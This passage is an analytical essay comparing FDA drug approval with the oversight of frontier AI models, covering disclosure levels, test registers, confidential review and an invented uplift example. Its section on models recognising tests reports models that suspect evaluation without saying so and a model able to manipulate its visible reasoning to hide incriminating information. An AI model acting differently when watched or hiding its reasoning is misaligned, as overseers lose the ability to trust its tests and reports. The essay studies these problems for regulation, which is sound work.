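The institute also describes how the FDA can inspect trial results, patient data and sometimes a company's internal emails in confidence, and publish only a summary. An AI regulator with similar access could study a transcript about making a pathogen, or the details of a costly training method, without releasing either. This part of drug review suits AI well because some AI evidence is more dangerous to publish than almost anything in a drug dossier.

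Neither institute wants to copy the FDA wholesale. Ada Lovelace suggests starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then tightening the requirements as the regulator learns. It also warns that high compliance costs favour large companies. AI Now takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It thinks the FDA's methods suit a particular application, such as software that reads X-rays, better than the general-purpose model underneath, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance.

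### Carpenter and Ezell's objection

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, examined the comparison with Carson Ezell, a colleague at Harvard. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the product. They argue that it works for drugs because several conditions hold:

- the regulator can tell what the product is and who is responsible for it
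- people know the main dangers, and tests can measure how likely they are
- the regulator can see that a test has taken place
- companies find it hard to develop or sell a product in secret

Liver damage is a known danger in the sense that doctors can define it, measure it and predict what it does to a patient. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 100, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people should produce about ten cases, whereas nobody has a comparable sample of AI catastrophes.

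Some AI dangers can be listed but not given a probability, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug review relies on large samples and well-defined risks, and they see AI's poor fit with that approach as perhaps the greatest obstacle to adopting it. The other main obstacle is enforcing the rules on testing and release.

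They leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The first federal drug law, in 1906, gave the government no veto over new medicines, and the law and the science of testing developed together over the following decades. They acknowledge that learning this slowly with AI could be disastrous if the worst harm came first.

Some of these concerns have eased since 2024. Laws in California, New York and the EU now define which developers they cover, and the leading developers are well known. Measuring the risks is still much harder than identifying the developers, except perhaps for the risk of hacking.

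### Eight features compared

| Feature | Medicine | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Could the gap close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | A defined substance at set doses | Developers change models and safeguards after release | Partly, if law requires notice and retesting |
| Agreed outcome measures | Company and regulator usually agree them before the main trial | Fairly objective for hacking, disputed for most other dangers | Depends on science |
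| Plan fixed in advance | Protocol and statistical analysis plan | No general duty to file a test plan | Yes, by law |
| Raw data to rerun | The FDA gets patient-level data; EMA usually does not | The EU can demand access; US testers need the developer's consent | Yes, by law, with enough staff and computing power |
| Power to refuse | No sale without approval | No approval needed; the EU can restrict a model, and the US has used export controls | Yes, by law |
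| Penalties for false submissions | Rejection, fines or prosecution | Fines of up to 3% of turnover in the EU and $1 million in California | Yes, by law |
| Time to review | Usually six or ten months after a 60-day check | Up to 30 days in the US; the EU may get the report after release | Partly, through longer reviews and faster tests |
| Monitoring after release | Side-effect reports and follow-up studies | Incident reports and developers' own logs | Mostly, except for models that people can download |

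Agreed outcome measures depend most on scientific progress. In a cancer trial, the company and the FDA may accept a shrinking tumour as a stand-in for longer life. In AI, hacking comes closest to having an agreed measure, because a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out. Testers cannot let a model help someone build a real biological weapon, so they use stand-ins such as questions about laboratory work. Experts disagree about how well these predict real danger. Medicine has the same problem, as the dispute over aducanumab and amyloid showed.

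The FDA also weighs benefits, which is why it can approve a toxic cancer drug. AI Now criticizes AI policy for focusing on harm and rarely requiring evidence that a system works. A regulator that measured only a model's dangers would have little basis for deciding how much danger to accept.

A law could easily require developers to file a test plan setting out the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring and the danger threshold. But a drug company hopes its trial will show a large effect, while an AI developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous ability. Unlike the drug version, the plan should therefore set a minimum level of effort and let testers try harder if they find a better method. The developer could report both the result of the planned test and the highest result.

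An AI regulator could have better access to raw data than the FDA does. FDA statisticians can redo a trial's calculations but cannot rerun the trial, while testers with access to a model can repeat the experiment or vary it with new tasks. Fortune reported that by May 2026 the US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The power to refuse is mainly a political question. According to another Just Security article, the president could not have imposed compulsory licensing without authority from an existing or new act of Congress. But the export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the government can block a release without a licensing system.

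Critics of regulation dislike this arrangement too. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the present system may be worse, because it has no public standard, published reasons or clear route of appeal. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the federal framework voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear which models the framework covers. If the government is going to block models anyway, it would be better to do so under a law with published criteria.

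A company has more reason to be honest with a regulator whose approval it needs. Lying to a US federal agency is a crime even in a voluntary submission, so AI developers already face some risk. But a drug company also has to bring its next product to the same agency, and a reputation for dishonesty could harm it far more than a fine. AI Now argues that large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense. They would find it harder to ignore a regulator that could refuse their next model.

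The June order allows 30 days, compared with 90 in an early draft and ten months for drug review. A shorter period can suit some AI tests, because computers can run thousands of hacking attempts in days, whereas doctors had to follow men on apalutamide for years. Studies of whether a model helps people with laboratory work take longer, since testers have to recruit people and watch them work. A single deadline for all tests would therefore be a poor choice.

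Monitoring after release is weaker in medicine than its rules suggest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can log every request, while a drug company depends largely on doctors and patients to report problems. The developer can also switch the model off everywhere at once, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

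Regulators would still need to hear about harm that developers missed or chose not to disclose. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department, suggests the FDA's database of harmful incidents as a model for AI. It warns that vague rules could bring in too many reports, which would be a serious problem for a small office.

### Models change, and companies use them early

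Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a model's documentation can become outdated. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) on 9 June and revised it two days later, partly because the original described only the first version of the safeguards on frontier AI development. The next day, the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw the model. When Fable returned in July, it had new safeguards that passed more requests to weaker models, according to Londoño. A reviewer who had tested the June version would not have tested the version in use a few weeks later.

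Other companies can change a model too, by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a model has become a new product. Such changes also make it hard to combine evidence. If 5,000 patients take the same pill, their doctors' reports describe one product, but 5,000 companies may each have set up the same AI model differently.

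The FDA already has a partial answer for medical software. A company can submit a change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make after approval. It can then make those changes without new approval, but it still needs approval for a new medical use. A frontier developer might similarly agree to a plan that lets it tighten a filter freely but requires it to repeat the hacking tests after further training or after giving the model new tools. The plan would also have to cover loosened safeguards, which can make a model more dangerous without changing its abilities.

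The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the agency's idea of judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Both are easier to judge for a device with a stated medical purpose than for a model that people use for almost anything.

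Companies' internal use of AI models is a bigger gap. An abandoned drug on a laboratory shelf poses little risk to the public, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model, and the model itself could do damage, as the Hugging Face hack showed. A review that began only when a developer wanted to sell its model would come too late to prevent such an incident.

Drug regulation starts before a product is ready for sale. Before a company gives an experimental drug to its first American volunteer, it must file its plans with the FDA, which can stop the trial. The closest AI equivalent would be a check before a company's staff, or its other AI systems, began to use a powerful new model widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers notify regulators of large training runs. Officials would then at least know that a new model was coming.

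*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. California already requires confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. A law could also require a review before internal use begins, but legislators would have to define carefully when it begins, because developers try out many intermediate versions of a model during training.

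Reviewing the company could avoid some of these problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors assess developers' safety and security practices. An auditor could check how a company controls all its internal models without deciding which ones count as new products. But the auditor would still need evidence about particular models, because good procedures do not prove that a given model is safe.

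### Some test details are dangerous

A company can usually publish a trial protocol without spoiling the trial, because reading the protocol does not change a patient's blood test results or the size of a tumour. But publishing an AI test can spoil it or help an attacker.

Confidential review is therefore more useful for frontier AI than for medicine, where most secrecy protects businesses and patients' privacy. But the regulator has to explain its decisions without revealing the test. When the FDA rejects a drug, it tells the company why. Londoño complains that the government justified its action against Anthropic with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. A developer cannot answer criticism it has not seen, and a regulator that doesn't have to write down its reasons may make more mistakes.

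Law could solve much of this. Officials could give the developer a written explanation and let security-cleared experts examine the tasks and challenge the scoring. In proceedings that may end in a fine, EU rules already let a few named outside experts read confidential files on a developer's behalf. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the dangerous tests classified but publishing the criteria for choosing which models the government reviews. Developers would then know whether the rules applied to them, though outsiders still could not check the test results.

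### Models may recognise a test

Patients who know they are in a trial may report their symptoms differently, which is one reason for giving some of them a placebo. That knowledge hardly affects many other outcomes, such as liver function. But an AI model that can tell it is being tested may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use.

System cards from 2026 treat this as a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that in one set of behavioural tests the model's comments about being tested were about 30% more common than its predecessor's. Anthropic attributed the increase more to additional refusals and different wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. But researchers also looked at activity inside the model, which suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. In most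 of these it didn't say so, so reading the transcripts alone would have missed them.

OpenAI found similar problems with a later model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model discusses, in its written reasoning, how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Transformer reported OpenAI as saying that the model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. A regulator therefore cannot rely on that reasoning as a record of what the model did.

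Suppose a developer gives a regulator all 1,000 transcripts from a test of whether a model will sabotage its users' work, and none contains sabotage. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. But this holds only if the model behaves in the test as it does in normal use. If a detector flags 290 transcripts in which the model seems to suspect a test, the regulator might discard those and calculate a limit of 3 in 710, or about 0.4%. Even though the regulator has every transcript, that limit could be too low, because the detector may have missed some suspicion and the discarded transcripts may include the most tempting opportunities for sabotage.

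A model might suspect a test and still act exactly as it would otherwise, so none of this shows that it behaves badly when it thinks nobody is watching. But reviewers cannot tell from the transcripts alone whether a model is reliably honest or only careful during tests.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest gathering other kinds of evidence by studying models' internal workings and testing them in more realistic settings. Regulators can also learn from what happens outside planned tests of behaviour. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An AI dossier should therefore include incidents and evidence from ordinary use, and the regulator should expect to revise its conclusions. Although a law can require developers to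 hand over such evidence, regulators will need better science to judge how far to trust the tests.

### What is easier to check in AI

Few people could afford to repeat the apalutamide trial, but anyone can query a released AI model, and a research group can test one extensively for a tiny fraction of the cost of a drug trial. If a system card claims that a model refuses a type of request, outsiders may be able to find a counterexample the same day. Medicine has no equivalent check, because even a researcher with the full study report has to work with data that the company collected.

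This advantage shrinks for the most dangerous abilities. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch, the model's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in one index to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all of the firm's questions about biology and cybersecurity. Those refusals are useful evidence about the safeguards, but little evidence of what the model could do if someone got round them. Independent testers had no access to Claude Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic did not release publicly.

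## What outsiders can check at each level of disclosure

Outsiders who cannot test a model's most dangerous abilities must rely on what the developer or a regulator discloses. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model would help people make a biological weapon and reports a reassuring result. A careful reader would want to know whether the test took place, whether any results are missing, whether the arithmetic is right, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability, and whether the conclusion follows from the results.

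The table shows how well a reader could answer these questions at six levels of disclosure. At each level, the reader also has everything in the rows above.

| What outsiders get | Did the test take place? | Is anything missing? | Is the arithmetic right? | Was elicitation adequate? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | On the developer's word | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Rarely clear |
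| Regulator's statement that it reviewed the file | On the regulator's word too | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Rarely clear |
| Regulator's reasoned review | On the regulator's word too | Only gaps the regulator mentions | Only if the regulator checked it | Only the regulator's opinion | Often |
| Full report with redactions | Very probably | Departures from the plan, if it is included | Yes, from the totals | Partly | Usually |
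| Raw transcripts or data | Yes, barring forgery | Gaps in this test's records | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for the test as run |
| Means to rerun the test | Yes | Other tests may still be missing | Yes | Yes, by trying harder | Yes, within the test's limits |

### An invented example: "no significant uplift"

In an invented example, a developer gives 80 people with little laboratory training a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half may use the model and the internet, and half only the internet. Researchers call any extra success that the model brings "uplift". The developer writes in its system card that the model gave "no significant uplift".

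An unpublished table shows that 10 of the 40 people with the model succeeded (25%), compared with 6 of the 40 without it (15%). With groups this small, chance could easily produce that difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40), or about 8.9 points. The approximate 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 8.9, or about −7 to +27 points.

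The interval includes zero, so the developer's sentence is statistically correct. But two thirds more people succeeded with the model than without it, and the results are compatible with a model that raises the success rate from 15% to 42% as well as with one that slightly lowers it. Many readers would instead take the sentence to mean that the model hardly helped.

Readers of the summary also could not see how weak the test was. If the model really added 10 points, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. To find one four times in five, the developer would need about 250 people in each group.

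### What published reports leave out

Real system cards usually contain far more than one sentence, but researchers have found large gaps in them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to incident reports. Seven companies described their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could respond before the scores became final.

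The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged from 2024 and made some of the others stricter, so that year's average of 58 is not directly comparable.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their main model's abilities at release, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Four published risk tests at release, and outsiders could repeat only IBM's. IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to protect than a frontier developer.

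The index covers many subjects and does not examine any single test closely. For that purpose, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability. Its 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, cover the threat, how the test is designed and marked, elicitation, the scores, comparisons with people, and interpretation. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. The standard measures only how well a developer describes a test, so a bad test could get a full score if it is fully described.

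In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For the best-described test in each report, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

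All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and a clear statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Some omissions affected how readers would interpret the scores. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and an older model, o1, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's maker, SecureBio, later used a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement.

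Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. One of these comparisons was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test.

Three reports from one season cannot represent the whole industry. Reed and colleagues also thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, though more detail does not necessarily make the argument clearer. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, AI Lab Watch complains that companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, show that a model is safe.

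### When somebody else has read the file

Suppose, in the invented example, that a regulator announces it has reviewed the developer's study. Readers then know that the study exists and that an official had a chance to object, but not whether the official missed the small sample or noticed it and approved the model anyway.

An outside reviewer's statement is more useful when it addresses a specific point. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for the point in question, for example by confirming that elicitation followed good practice. Readers also need to know who is vouching. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

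If the regulator published its reasons, readers could argue with them. It might write that the study could not rule out an increase of 27 points, but that the regulator accepted the release because the model's filters block most dangerous requests. A researcher who knew how to bypass the filters would then see that the decision rested on a weak safeguard.

The nearest real example comes from METR, an evaluation group, rather than a regulator. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of them thought it could.

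The model's system card disclosed that five of the 16 had first answered differently and that Anthropic had then followed up with them. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected that the company had counted this as a negative answer (METR, 2026).

The lowest answer available was also "<50% chance". As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out, someone who chose it could have meant anything from 0% to 50%. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It considered Anthropic's published evidence inadequate.

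A reader with only the risk report would have accepted the right conclusion for poor reasons. That matters less here, but the same kind of survey could reassure people about a more dangerous model.

This review also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could have vetoed publication, but it did not do so or remove anything. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could request an outside review of the company's next such report, in August 2026, but had not done so.

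### Reports, transcripts and reruns

With a redacted copy of the full report, readers of the invented study could calculate the interval themselves. They could also compare the results with the plan and see, for example, that each participant had only two hours with the model. A real attacker might spend months, so readers could reasonably call the elicitation too weak. But if the developer had blacked out the task itself, readers could not judge how closely it resembled weapons work. STREAM proposes publishing a sample question with the dangerous words removed, so readers can still see how hard it is.

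Readers also have to trust that the redactions are fair. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the model. The public version omitted five passages. An outside reader with this access can check whether the hidden text would change the conclusion.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposes keeping much of this material from the public. Its *Issue Brief* divides information about biological safety tests into three tiers. The public would get the main findings, results on public tests and the study's limitations. Trusted networks would get the detailed methods, and specific weaknesses in a model would stay private. Keeping the weaknesses private is sensible, but if most of the methods stay in trusted networks, the public will have little way of judging how well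 the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

Transcripts can reveal mistakes that don't show up in a table of results. Suppose the transcripts in the invented study show that the model refused to help 12 of the 40 users. The developer would then have measured what the model does with its safeguards on, rather than its full ability.

Suppose also that the graders had wrongly failed four people in the group with the model. The corrected scores would be 14 of 40 with the model and 6 of 40 without it, a difference of 20 percentage points with an approximate interval of +2 to +38. The four grading errors would have turned a significant result into "no significant uplift". Outsiders can use the transcripts to check the judgements behind the numbers, as they could with the case report forms in Study 329, the trial of paroxetine in teenagers.

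To rerun the test, outsiders would need the tasks, the scoring rules, the elicitation settings and access to the same version of the model. They could then give people more time, switch off the safeguards or recruit larger groups. Rerunning a study with 500 participants would be expensive.

Only trusted testers could do this for dangerous tasks. SecureBio has assessed several models before release and published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 independently of the developer. The public can therefore read an outsider's findings without seeing the test itself.

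Even an auditor inside the company may miss a lot. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the next, the auditor spends months and repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results but not a sophisticated fraud. The paper estimates that the first type of audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the second roughly $1 million or more. It describes the highest level, which would detect deliberate deception, as infeasible today.

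According to Epoch AI, automatically scored question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Reproducing every score would not show how well these questions predict real danger.

### Results that nobody reported

At all six levels of disclosure, outsiders may know nothing about a test the developer left out, however much they know about the others. *GardenBench* (2026) describes this as a common problem with AI benchmarks, because developers can publish favorable results and withhold weaker ones. With tests of dangerous abilities, developers are tempted to withhold the high scores instead.

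A register of planned tests would help outsiders notice missing results. In a second invented example, a developer must list its tests before running them. It registers eight, and its system card later reports six, all below the danger threshold. Readers who saw only the card would think the model had passed every test, but the register lets them see that two results are missing, both from tests of whether the model can break into a company's network.

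The register does not show what happened in those two tests. The software may have crashed, or the model may have crossed the threshold. But a regulator or journalist would know which tests to ask about.

The EU's food safety register works similarly, but an AI version would be easier to evade. A two-year rat study is hard to hide, and EU laboratories must separately notify the register of it. An AI developer can try a test on its own computers in an afternoon, then register only the tests it expects the model to pass. Rules would have to cover these trial runs, and outside evaluators could notify the register of the tests they run.

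Public records of AI tests contain little sign that testers registered their plans in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Its database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

They also looked at 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. Some of these details may exist elsewhere, because the team drew partly on leaderboards and other collections.

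For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, either only the developer or only outsiders had reported results. The team could compare scores from different organisations on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers usually could not tell because the settings were not reported.

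Reed and colleagues suggest, as a modest start, that developers publish examples of the results that would make them raise their estimate of a model's risk before they test it. The examples would not bind developers, who could still change their interpretation as they learned more.
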